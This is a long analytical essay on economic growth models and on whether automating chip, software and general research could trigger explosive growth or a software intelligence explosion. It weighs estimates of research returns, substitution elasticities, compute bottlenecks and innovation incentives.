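It is also hard to show that research effort caused the progress. If chips had improved by 35% a year regardless of research spending, dividing the two growth rates would still give 5, although the true returns would be zero. Erdil and colleagues found the same weakness in the economy-wide data. Productivity and research effort rose so closely together (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 years of data contained about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations. They couldn't reject the possibility that research effort had no effect, and they say that a similar criticism applies to the other industries Bloom and colleagues studied. They also cite Guzey and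 others, who argued earlier that the results depend on how one measures research effort, especially for Moore's law.

Few people would conclude that chip research achieves nothing. But we can't tell from a long, steady trend whether the effects of research are strong or weak, so anyone who believes r_H is 5 must rely partly on other knowledge of how chips improve.

For general research, the same doubts matter much less. Assuming that research has some effect, Erdil and colleagues estimate r_A at about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06. Using 0.25 instead of 0.32 raises the uniform threshold only from 13.3% to 13.5%.

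### Estimates for software

With r_S at about 1, software research is roughly at the threshold where it could drive an explosion on its own. People call this a software intelligence explosion because it would not require more or better chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that feedback within AI research could overcome diminishing returns. The evidence is too weak to show whether r_S is above or below 1.

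The most detailed early estimate is for Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Erdil and colleagues measured its progress between 2013 and 2024 by how much less computing power each new version needed to play as well as an older one. They measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the growth rates gives an r of 2.4. But when they fitted the idea production function to the detailed record, they got a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83.

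The two methods disagree because dividing growth rates is valid only in balanced growth. At an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19%. Stockfish was improving much faster than that, which suggests it was still in an early period of rapid progress. Other estimates that divide growth rates may have the same problem, though the method is safer for chips, whose growth rate stayed about the same for decades.

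The chess estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so it is not clearly below 1. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because contributors may run more tests when they expect progress.

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four other kinds of software. Their central estimates were 1.08 for linear programming (a standard method for planning problems), 1.44 for computer vision, 1.58 for reinforcement learning and 3.54 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Each estimate rests on a single average rate of progress, and the value for reinforcement learning could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 3.67. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concluded from this work that hyperbolic growth in software is plausible and worth preparing for, but not established.

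Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, updated the estimates for AI and added language models. Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.8 when they measure research effort by the number of published papers. They also measured effort more directly, with data on OpenAI's computing power and staff from late 2022 onwards. Each year, computing power grew about 3.7-fold, staff grew about 2.3-fold and software efficiency tripled. Weighting computing power at two thirds, its approximate share of research spending, gives an r of about 0.96.

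Both measures miss research done elsewhere. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision, and OpenAI builds on academic work. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research inside AI companies. Including it would therefore lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r, but that estimate would apply to AI research as a whole rather than to one company's laboratory.

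Measuring the output of software research is difficult too. The data show how much less computing power it takes to train an AI model of a given ability, while S in the growth model is the amount of useful work that AI systems do on a given set of chips. Ho and Whitfill point out that the two match only if the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency. A more efficient training method could instead produce a more intelligent model, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers such a model is worth.

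### A newer estimate and its range

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that r_S is about 1 by dividing the growth rate of training efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. They assume that training efficiency triples each year and that the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments also roughly triple.

This result depends on how fast software improves, and estimates of that rate vary widely. Those collected by Cunningham and colleagues range from a 1.5-fold yearly gain in training efficiency for small models to a tenfold gain for the entire process of building a model. If research effort triples each year, these estimates imply values of r_S from 0.37 to 2.1. The table shows how the uniform threshold changes across this range and for lower values of r_H.

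| | r_H = 5 | r_H = 2.5 | r_H = 1 | No chip term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r_S = 0.37 | 14% | 23% | 34% | 53% |
| r_S = 1 | 13% | 20% | 28% | 40% |
| r_S = 2.1 | 12% | 16% | 22% | 28% |

If chip research has returns of 5, even large errors in r_S hardly affect the uniform threshold. They matter much more if only software research is automated. At an r_S of 2.1, automating 48% of the work would be enough for an explosion, while at 0.37 even full automation would fall far short.

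Research effort is also becoming harder to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues note that this implies much faster growth in total research effort than they assumed, but they don't know how much OpenAI spends on AI coding. If software progress has not sped up to match, r_S is lower than their estimate.

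They also express the software threshold without counting tasks, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Training has to become roughly 15% more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. At an r_S of 1, maintaining that progress takes about 15% more research effort, so software progress sustains its own acceleration only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

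Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Anthropic staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, and the score had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is probably too high, but they expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

### Computing power for experiments

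Researchers need computing power to test new software, and AI labour can't fully replace it. If computing power provides two thirds of research input and labour one third, a 1% rise in AI labour without more chips raises research input by only a third of a per cent, even if AI does all the labour. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates by three, which brings all of them below 1. On these numbers, software research can't cause an explosion without more or better chips. If extra labour can't make up for a shortage of computing power at all, an explosion from software alone is impossible, however high r_S is.

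Because software research depends on experiments, more and better chips also speed it up directly, including experiments that people design. Suppose that r_S is 1, that computing power for experiments grows with the number and quality of chips, and that machines take over the same share of human work everywhere. Adding this feedback to the sum lowers the uniform threshold from 13% to about 9%. Accounting for experiments therefore weakens the case for an explosion from software alone but strengthens the case for one that includes chips.

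Software progress may also depend on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence by Gundlach and others that training methods improve faster for the largest models than for small ones. Some of the measured progress may therefore have required more computing power. If so, software progress would slow when the supply of chips stopped growing, and r_S would be lower for an explosion based on software alone.

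### Double counting and missing equipment

Davidson and colleagues point out that their calculation counts some progress twice. The estimate of r_A comes from productivity growth in the whole economy, which came partly from better chips and software. The model already includes those gains through r_H and r_S, so the correct r_A must be lower. The effect is small when chip research is part of the loop, where dropping the r_A term altogether raises the uniform threshold only from 13% to 14%. Without the chip term, dropping r_A raises the threshold from 40% to 50%.

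They also leave out conventional research capital, such as laboratory equipment. Including it would strengthen the feedback and lower the threshold, because a richer economy buys more equipment even for human researchers. In government data, equipment, materials, rent and depreciation make up 17% of research costs in the semiconductor industry. If equipment has that weight in chip research and r_H stays at 5, the uniform threshold falls from 13.3% to about 12.5%.

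## When the remaining human tasks are essential

The 13% threshold assumes that σ is 1. If σ is below 1, the remaining human tasks limit research no matter how many machines there are. In that case, unless β is below zero, growth can't explode while people keep any fixed set of research tasks, no matter how small the set is or how high r is. How relevant the earlier thresholds remain depends on how far σ is below 1 and whether the set of human tasks keeps shrinking.

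### Why extra machines matter less and less

Suppose machines do 90% of research tasks and people do the other 10%. At σ = 0.5, research works like a series of steps done one after another, and 1/R is the time that one unit of research takes:

1/R = f_A²/M + (1−f_A)²/H

The first term is the time the machines' steps take, and the second is the time the people's steps take. With 90 machines and 10 researchers, the terms are 0.009 and 0.001, so R is 100. Having ten times as many machines cuts the first term to 0.0009 but leaves the second unchanged.

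The effective weight of machines, η, is the machines' share of the total time, because a 1% rise in M shortens only that part. It starts at 0.9, the same as the automated share, and falls as machines multiply because their steps take up a smaller share of the time. The loop gain in the table uses η in place of f_A. The calculation is based on an r of 0.6 and a labour share of 0.6 before further automation, with machines also doing half of the work humans previously did in goods production, where σ is still 1.

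| Machines | R if σ = 1 | R if σ = 0.5 | η if σ = 0.5 | Loop gain if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 100 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| 900 | 794 | 526 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 9,000 | 6,310 | 917 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 90,000 | 50,100 | 991 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

This economy starts well above the threshold, but the first tenfold increase in machines pushes it below. With ten researchers doing a tenth of the tasks, the research input cannot exceed 1,000 however many machines are added, so in the long run A grows as slowly as it would with a fixed number of researchers and no machines.

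For other values of σ the formula is

R^(−k) = f_A·(M/f_A)^(−k) + (1−f_A)·(H/(1−f_A))^(−k), with k = (1−σ)/σ.

η falls towards zero whenever σ is below 1, but the fall is much slower when σ is close to 1. The next table starts from the same 90 machines and 10 researchers.

| σ | Rise in machines before the loop gain falls to 1 | Rise in research input by then | Largest possible rise in research input |
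|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.6-fold | 2-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.8 | 6,600-fold | 625-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 1 | it never does | no limit | no limit |

At σ = 0.3 the feedback ends almost as soon as it starts. At σ = 0.8 there is still no singularity, but a 625-fold rise in research input, if sustained, would eventually multiply A by almost 50. The outcome therefore depends on how far σ is below 1. If tasks in goods production are essential too, labour's weight there rises back towards 1 as machines multiply, and the loop gain falls sooner than the table shows.

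### Unlimited output from some of the tasks

Jones and Tonetti use the same logic to ask how much richer the economy would be if some of its tasks became free and unlimited while nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, Jones and Tonetti show that output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so if steps that take up 2% of the time become instant, the other steps can happen about 2% more often. They apply the formula to software, which is about 2% of US GDP, and to cognitive work, which they take to be half of all paid work and so a third of GDP.

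| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

(The paper gives 18% rather than 19%.) At σ = 1 the gain would be infinite in both columns, because unlimited output of any one task would be enough to produce it.

The 2% covers only what software does now. If unlimited programming let firms automate tasks that people do today, which is what most people who expect a lot from AI have in mind, s would be larger. The formula also leaves displaced workers idle. In the cognitive case they earned half of all wages, so if they moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the number of workers on those tasks would double. The one-off gain would then be about 48% at σ = 0.3 and 100% at σ = 0.5, which is large but not explosive.

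The popular version of the argument is that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In slides from a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) suggests that making 17 of a chain's 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. Whether the effects are modest depends on σ. If all the links cost the same, the formula gives a 2.3-fold rise in output at σ = 0.3 and a 6.7-fold rise at σ = 0.5.

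### Evidence on σ

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 for the whole economy, based on studies of substitution between capital and labour. Gechert and others reviewed many such studies and argue for an average of 0.3, while one more recent paper finds 0.4 to 0.5 and another finds 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat all of these estimates as upper limits on σ between tasks. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them on tasks already automated and also automate more tasks. The studies measure both responses together, which makes substitution look easier than it is for a fixed set of automated tasks.

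They also point to the share of US business income that goes to owners of information technology. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power kept growing rapidly. If σ were 1, better computers would have left the share unchanged, and new uses for them would have raised it. Jones makes the same point in an essay with the same title as the talk. A desktop computer today gives each of us 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive, partly because a person still has to decide which matrix the computer should invert.

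Research could have a different σ from the rest of the economy. For US research between 1968 and 2019, Growiec and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.7 to 0.8 between equipment and researchers, and they reject a value of 1. At those values, if equipment accounts for 13% of research costs, as in US company accounts, an unlimited supply of equipment alone would raise research input by only about 40% to 75%.

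Growiec and colleagues argue that research equipment has become scarce, and that ideas have not become harder to find. The number of new patent applications grew by 3.2% a year, almost as fast as the stock of research equipment (3.4%) and faster than the number of researchers (2.1%). When they account for both inputs, research productivity shows no downward trend. On this view, Bloom and colleagues mistake a shortage of equipment for a shortage of ideas because they divide research output by the number of researchers alone.

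The disagreement is partly about what counts as constant productivity. Growiec and colleagues count new patents, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure the percentage growth of knowledge. If a given research effort always yields the same number of new ideas, β is 1, not 0. By the percentage measure, patenting per researcher fell by 1.3% a year in the same data. The raw figures also don't clearly show that equipment lagged behind researchers, since growth in the number of researchers plus growth in their productivity comes to about 3.1% a year, slightly less than the growth in equipment. Whether equipment lagged depends on how productive it was, which Growiec and colleagues estimate rose and fell over the period without a lasting trend. Their main results hold up when they replace patent counts with breakthrough patents or a refined measure of productivity growth.

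Even if they are right, a shortage of equipment is not much of an obstacle to explosive growth, because equipment is accumulable. An economy in which machines do the researchers' work can build more laboratories as well as more machine researchers, so no input to research stays fixed. A low σ prevents an explosion only when the scarce input doesn't grow with output.

The same distinction matters for AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the first attempt to estimate σ between computing power and researchers in leading AI companies. In the baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so more or better researchers could make up for a fixed supply of chips. In the second model, which allows for experiments that have to grow along with the largest AI systems, σ is about zero. Research would need computing power and researchers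 in fixed proportions, so a million extra AI researchers without extra chips would add almost nothing.

Whitfill and Wu warn that their data on research computing and wages are limited, and they plan randomised trials to measure σ directly. For now, the two estimates differ too much to support a firm conclusion. Even if the second is correct, it would rule out only an explosion driven by software alone.

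Cunningham and colleagues add four possible bottlenecks to their model: human labour, computing power for experiments, computing power for training, and data. A shortage of labour or of computing power for experiments weakens the effect of more capable AI on research, while a shortage of data or of computing power for training weakens the effect of better methods on AI's capabilities. Human labour is the only one of the four that clearly does not accumulate.

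None of these studies measures the σ that the thresholds depend on, which is how well AI researchers can substitute for human ones. Growiec and colleagues studied telescopes and computers that people operate, and Whitfill and Wu studied chips. We may learn little from past equipment about machines that can do a researcher's job.

### Automation that keeps up with the machines

If automation continues, people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and η need not fall as machines multiply. The formula for R gives

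machines' weight ÷ people's weight = (f_A/(1−f_A))^(1/σ) × (M/H)^(−(1−σ)/σ).

The first factor rises as machines take over more tasks, and the second falls as machines per researcher increase. They cancel when the ratio of human to automated tasks shrinks (1−σ) times as fast as the number of machines per researcher grows. Davidson and colleagues give this condition. If automation is at least this fast, η never falls, and an economy past the σ = 1 threshold stays past it.

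The lower σ is, the faster automation has to be. The table shows the automated share needed to keep η at 0.9, starting from an automated share of 90%.

| Rise in machines per researcher | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 97.8% | 96.6% | 93.4% |
| 100-fold | 99.6% | 98.9% | 95.8% |
| 1,000-fold | 99.9% | 99.6% | 97.3% |

Automation did keep up in goods production over the past seven decades. There, η is capital's share of income. In Jones and Tonetti's data for US private business, that share was 35% in 1950, 33% in 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023. They calculate that it would have fallen almost to zero by 2023 if automation had stopped in 1950. This is the strongest evidence that a σ well below 1 doesn't by itself make machines unimportant.

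The conditions for explosive growth would be much harder to meet. Machines in private business improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If machine labour per researcher instead doubled every year, the ratio of human to automated tasks would have to fall by 38% every year at σ = 0.3, even when automation reached the hardest tasks.

Technical progress in AI might itself automate more of the remaining human tasks. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it both gets more research out of each unit of computing power and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Suppose a 1% advance raises machine labour by e% and shrinks the human share by m%. With a fixed number of chips and researchers, and few human tasks left, η does not fall if m is at least (1−σ)·e.

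Slower automation does not necessarily prevent an explosion either. If m is smaller than that, people's tasks eventually limit research, but each advance still lets researchers concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises research input by m/(1−σ)%. Take σ = 0.5, e = 1 and m = 0.4. Every 1% advance then raises research input by 0.8% instead of 1%, so the value of r needed for a software explosion rises from 1 to 1.25. The threshold is higher, but it still exists. It disappears only if m falls to zero, that is, if progress stops shrinking the human share. (This model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips would end the explosion first.)

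*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the literature and reaches a similar view, that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion in AI research if automation advances quickly enough. The support for this is indirect, and the review describes the evidence on computing power as mixed.

### Jones and Tonetti's model of continuing automation

The second half of Jones and Tonetti's paper models the whole economy with continuing automation. It uses a lab-equipment model, so automating goods production also automates research. New ideas make both machines and people better at every task, but they help machines far more. Automation therefore results from research as well as rising wages, and it speeds up research in turn.

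Long-run growth depends on the last few tasks that people still do. Jones and Tonetti consider three cases. If machines can never do about 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve, which they put at 0.5% a year. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. In the baseline case, the human share of tasks keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it. Their examples of tasks that might stay human for several decades include running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

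The outcome in the baseline case depends on an index, Φ, which plays the part of the loop gain:

Φ = r·[θ_L + θ_K·s/(1−s)]

θ_L and θ_K are the percentage improvements in people and machines from 1% more ideas, and s is the share of income that capital ends up with. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1.

In the version that matches US private business, a 1% rise in ideas makes machines 4.13% better and people 0.5% better. Once investment has caught up, the better machines raise output by 2.36% (with s at about 0.36) and the better people raise it by 0.5%. Output rises by 2.86% in total, and research spending rises by the same percentage. Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1 and β at 3, so r is one third. The extra research therefore adds 0.95% to the stock of ideas, which makes Φ 0.95.

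In their second version, they assume that AI makes all machines improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. A 1% rise in ideas then makes machines 9.96% better, and Φ is 2.06.

σ enters through s. In this model capital's share settles at

s = 1/(μ(1−σ)),

where μ measures how steeply machines' advantage over people declines towards the hardest tasks. Capital's share doesn't fall to zero, even at σ = 0.3, because automation keeps exactly in step with the improvement of machines. If σ rose while μ stayed the same, s and Φ would rise as well, and at a σ of about 0.75 Φ would become infinite. (The paper lists μ as 3.46, which would give an s of 0.41 and a Φ of 1.13. A value of 3.93, listed for a neighbouring parameter, reproduces the reported results, so the two have probably changed places.)

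### How firm is 0.95?

A Φ of 0.95 is very close to the threshold of 1. Φ is proportional to r, so with everything else fixed, r has to rise by only 5%, from 0.333 to 0.351, for Φ to reach the threshold. This is equivalent to lowering β from 3 to 2.85. No estimate of r is nearly that precise. Ekerdt and Wu's correction for the falling ability of researchers would raise r by 85% and Φ to about 1.8.

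There is also a reason to think 0.95 is too high. Jones and Tonetti's r measures research input in people, but their model needs an r that measures it in goods. The conversion that lowers Bloom and colleagues' r from 0.32 to 0.21 would lower Φ to about 0.6. Making both corrections gives a Φ of roughly 0.87.

The other inputs matter just as much. Jones and Tonetti show that Φ is approximately

(yearly improvement in people + automation rate/(1−σ)) ÷ growth of total output.

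The automation rate is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With people improving by 0.5% a year, an automation rate of 1.7%, σ of 0.3 and output growth of 3%, the formula gives a Φ of 0.98. Φ reaches 1 if σ is 0.32 or the automation rate is 1.75%. But if ChatGPT's estimates of past automation are twice as high as they should be, Φ is only about 0.57.

Whether the model predicts explosive growth is sensitive to estimates that have changed between versions of the paper. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5 and estimated that machines improved 5 percentage points a year faster than people. Φ for private business was 1.40, so growth exploded in the baseline case. By March they had lowered σ to 0.3 and the machines' advantage to 3.6 points, and Φ had dropped to 0.95, below the threshold for explosive growth. They still warn that the numbers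 may change, and Jones's slides from May show revised simulations.

Even if Φ is only 0.95, income per person eventually grows by 19% a year when the population grows by 1% a year, although the economy takes a very long time to get close to that rate.

### A fixed list of tasks

One objection to this kind of model is that its list of tasks never changes, even though nobody repaired computers or filled in spreadsheets in 1900. Jones and Tonetti reply that many apparently new tasks are new ways of doing old ones. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In the model, the tractor is a better procedure for the old task. They have also tried a version in which people invent new goods that require new tasks. It was much more complicated, and many of its predictions were the same.

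A changing list of tasks might speed up growth or slow it down. When σ is below 1, adding another essential task can reduce output, because it creates another possible weak link. For example, automation adds a human task if people have to check what machines produce. But the economy could also drop tasks that look essential today, as when a new product meets the same need without the step that was holding up the old one.

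A different criticism is that the model assigns each task to either machines or people, so a better computer never makes a person better at a task that remains human. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) suggests that people and AI may do the hardest tasks together, which would let progress in AI raise output on the tasks where it is scarce.

Φ would reach 1 if 1% more ideas made people 0.64% better at their remaining tasks, instead of Jones and Tonetti's 0.5%. AI assistance could plausibly produce such a small change. But that would not be enough if some tasks had to stay human permanently. Further improvements in machines would then stop mattering, and growth would explode only if 1% more ideas made people at least 3% better. A defender of the model could also split a shared task into smaller ones, some for machines and some for people, which would bring back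 the original problem.

Coey would also add digital workers as a separate kind of labour that firms can accumulate. This doesn't change the model much unless digital workers can do tasks that existing machines can't. Otherwise they are just more capital, and people remain the bottleneck. If they can do every task, none is left for people, so σ no longer matters in this respect, and the model already predicts an explosion. The disagreement is therefore about how soon AI and robots will be able to do the last tasks.

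### The past as a guide

Most of Coey's other objections are about using the past to predict the effects of AI. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks in the same proportion. Coey argues that real firms would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. Jones's slides partly support this, since they describe weak links as the source of scarcity and therefore of high returns. A firm that automated the last human step in a process would probably make a lot of money.

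But firms had the same incentive in the past. They achieved the measured automation rate of about 1.7% a year while trying to replace their most expensive workers, so the model's parameters already include some directed research. The objection succeeds only if AI makes research easier to direct, or if the rewards rise a good deal as fewer human tasks remain.

The model also doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it leaves out the software and chip loops that lower the σ = 1 threshold from 65% to 13%. Adding these loops to a model with σ below 1 would raise the gain while automation kept up. But adding them would not remove the limit if people kept a fixed set of tasks in every field of research, because η would fall in each field.

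Coey's most basic doubt is whether λ and β will keep their pre-AI values, since AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. Because a 5% change in r is enough to take Φ past 1, this objection weakens the 0.95 figure more than it weakens the model. But to take Φ past 1, AI would have to change r, not just speed up research. In the January version, Jones and Tonetti also tried a one-time 25% rise in research productivity, which brought the acceleration forward but didn't change Φ.

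Jones responds to the general objection that history is a poor guide. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all changed the economy, yet US growth stayed at about 2% a year, and Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept it from slowing. Even impressive technology can take a long time to remove the last weak links. Self-driving cars were still spreading more than 20 years after completing a course in a 2005 US government competition. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

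These examples show that replacing a whole job takes longer than automating its most visible task. They are weaker evidence about systems that can learn many tasks at once, because the self-driving car and the scan reader were each built for one purpose. Jones and Tonetti allow for a break with the past in their second version, but they regard both versions as extremes and think reality is likely to be a mixture. On their numbers, a small share of the second version would be enough for Φ to reach 1, because machines would have to move only about 4% of the way from the private-business rate of improvement per idea to the computer-industry rate.

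## Scarce inputs and weak incentives that could stop the feedback

Even if machines could do every human task, other obstacles could weaken the feedback from output to research. Land doesn't accumulate, for instance, and companies may stop paying for research if rivals overtake their inventions too quickly. Some of these obstacles only raise the threshold for explosive growth, while others would prevent it at any level of automation.

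### Land, minerals and energy

Davidson and colleagues' condition puts the threshold at 13% of human tasks and assumes that only people and capital make goods. Suppose instead that land, minerals and energy have a combined weight of 10% and that nobody can increase their supply. If the other weights shrink in proportion, labour's weight falls from 0.6 to 0.54 and capital's from 0.4 to 0.36. A 1% rise in AI labour then raises output by 0.54f_Y%, and the investment that follows multiplies this by 1/(1−0.36). The result is 0.84f_Y%, compared with f_Y% before. General research also contributes slightly less, because capital amplifies productivity less, so the condition becomes

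0.84f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.5f_A > 1.

The fixed factor raises the threshold only from 13.3% of tasks to 13.6%, because most of the feedback comes from better chips and software. Without progress in those two fields, the fixed factor matters more. With a single research sector and r at 0.32, it raises the threshold from 65% to 74%.

A weight of 10% for natural resources is probably too high, since Trammell and Korinek put it below 5% and see no clear upward trend. They calculate that at 5%, fully automating goods production would raise long-run growth more than tenfold even if research got no feedback. Productivity growth of 1% a year would then support output growth of 20%, compared with 1.5% when capital's weight is a third.

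These results assume that extra machines can always make up for scarce resources (σ = 1). If they can't, the resources' share of income rises as machines multiply. With all human tasks automated, the loop gain is r divided by that share, so at r = 0.32 growth keeps accelerating until the share reaches 32%. Starting from 5%, the share would reach that level once machines had grown ninefold relative to resources at σ = 0.5, or about 6,400-fold at σ = 0.8. In the long run, output could grow only as fast as people or machines found ways to get more out of each unit of resources. The loop gain would fall to r, and growth would explode only if r were above 1.

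Trammell and Korinek note that estimates of σ for energy are often far below 1 over short periods and much higher over long ones. The short-period estimates may be the relevant ones, because explosive growth would leave little time to adapt. However, a shortage of rare-earth metals need not be permanent, because they are present at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust and could be extracted with enough energy.

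### Experiments that have to run in sequence

With a constant λ, more research always speeds up progress, although the gain may be small. Trammell and Korinek describe a ceiling that growth can't exceed however much research is done, which could exist if some experiments have to wait for others. The table compares the two cases, starting from 2% growth in A and assuming a ceiling of 4% in the last column. It shows the immediate effect of more research, before ideas get harder to find.

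| Research input | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 | Ceiling of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 times | 6.3% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| 100 times | 20% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 times | 63% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 1 million times | 2,000% | 8.0% | 4.0% |

For increases in research of up to a thousandfold, a constant λ of 0.1 is hard to distinguish from a ceiling. The difference matters because a low constant λ still allows an explosion if β is low enough, whereas a ceiling makes λ fall towards zero. In the last column, a 1% rise in research initially raises the flow of ideas by 0.5%, but by only 0.09% after research has grown tenfold and 0.01% after it has grown a hundredfold.

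Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, finds some kind of ceiling plausible, because perhaps no research team could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. This is a good reason to think a ceiling exists, but it gives little idea of how high it is. A ceiling of 100% a year would still allow far faster growth than any country has ever had.

A limit on how fast ideas grow also doesn't cap output growth if machines make all the goods. Output growth would then accelerate without becoming explosive. If A grew at 4% a year, the growth rate of output would double about every 17 years.

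Growth could still explode if better technology raised the ceiling fast enough, for example because better instruments shortened experiments. If the ceiling started at 4% and rose in proportion to A^0.1, the singularity would be 250 years away.

### Innovators who lose their monopoly

The models so far assume that research gets a fixed share of output or capital. But companies pay for research to profit from it, and they stop profiting when a rival invents something better. Economists call this creative destruction, and call models built on it Schumpeterian, after Joseph Schumpeter.

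In the simplest version, set out by Aghion and colleagues, the value of an innovation is

yearly profit / (interest rate + yearly chance of being overtaken).

Suppose the interest rate is 5% and an innovation costs four times the yearly profit it brings. Research pays only if the yearly chance of being overtaken is 20% or less, so an innovation lasts five years on average. If each one raises productivity by 10%, productivity grows by about 2% a year. Now suppose the economy, profits and research costs all double. Companies could afford twice as much laboratory equipment, but if they used it to innovate faster, each innovation would lose its monopoly too soon to repay its cost.

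For this reason, as Trammell and Korinek point out, many Schumpeterian models use capital as the only research input without predicting an explosion. Growth in these models is limited by how fast firms can innovate and still recover their costs, so extra resources for research don't speed it up. Cheaper research raises this limit. If automation halved the cost of an innovation relative to its profit, the chance of being overtaken that firms could tolerate would rise from 20% to 45% a year, and growth would rise to a little over 4%. Growth would accelerate without end only if the relative cost kept falling towards zero.

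Automating only part of research could even slow growth. In a second model by Aghion and colleagues, innovation has two steps. First a new general technology arrives, and then human researchers develop a product that uses it. If AI makes the first step instant, new products become obsolete sooner, so people have less reason to develop them. Aghion and colleagues conclude that human research would stop and growth would fall to zero.

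Growth can fall in this model, but the published equations don't support a fall to zero. When a new general technology arrives, the old product keeps earning profits until somebody develops a replacement, which still takes time. If the first step is instant, the model reduces to the simple one-step version, where research continues as long as it is profitable. If each step used to take ten years and research effort stayed the same, making the first step instant would double the pace of innovation. Growth would fall only if research effort fell by more than half, which can happen in the model when research was barely profitable before the change.

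Aghion and colleagues add that growth can explode again if machines can also do the second step. They also note that if speeding up the first step costs money, companies will stop paying for it once nobody wants to do the second.

Publicly funded research avoids the problem because a government doesn't need a monopoly to justify the spending. The size of the research budget doesn't affect the threshold, so even a government that spent a fixed 0.5% of output on automated research could set off an explosion in the model if companies adopted the results. The explosion would come later than with a larger budget.

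In-house research only partly avoids the problem of imitation. An AI developer that uses its own discoveries to build its next model gets some of the benefit before rivals catch up, and it can keep the discoveries secret. But Aghion and colleagues expect AI to make copying easier too. A moderate threat of imitation can push leading companies to innovate faster to stay ahead, while a severe threat discourages them from innovating. They also suggest that inventors may stop patenting and rely on secrecy, which would protect their profits but slow the spread of ideas to the rest of the economy.

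### More products instead of better ones

Peretto's model, in which new firms divide up the research effort, is what economists call a second-wave endogenous growth model. In these models, growth stays flat because companies spread a growing number of researchers over a growing number of products. Machine researchers might spread out in the same way, with a million of them working on a million products and no product improving any faster.

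The original models are hard to reconcile with Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity falls even within narrow fields. In *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2025) address this with a model in which ideas for improving any one product run out, but new kinds of product keep arriving with room for improvement, as digital cameras did when film cameras had little left to improve. They assume that each new product starts at a quality proportional to the current average. Without this assumption, growth would again depend on population. When they fit the model to US data, ending population growth of 1% a year lowers growth per head only from 2% to 1.78%.

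Their model has only human workers, but its numbers don't rule out an explosion under full automation. An extra percentage point of workforce growth adds 1.22 points to growth in total output, because a larger workforce also develops more kinds of products. If machines did all the work and their number grew as fast as output, each round of the feedback would be bigger than the last, so no constant growth rate would be possible.

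Trammell has a more basic objection to second-wave models. In almost all of them, a country could grow much faster by making fewer kinds of product and concentrating its researchers on them. The models also assume that large enough quantities of old products can make up for a lack of new ones. A country that shrank its product range fast enough could therefore reach any level of output as quickly as it liked. Trammell finds it hard to believe that every country, firm and charity has overlooked such an opportunity. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) develops the same argument and estimates that, under standard assumptions, permanently returning to the product variety of early modern times would be worth as much as a roughly hundredfold rise in output.

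One way to avoid this conclusion is to assume that returns to research on any single product fall very steeply, with a ceiling as the extreme case. For this reason, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues cap how fast a product can improve. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* calls the evidence for such steep diminishing returns questionable and concludes that the growing number of products is not the main reason growth has failed to speed up.

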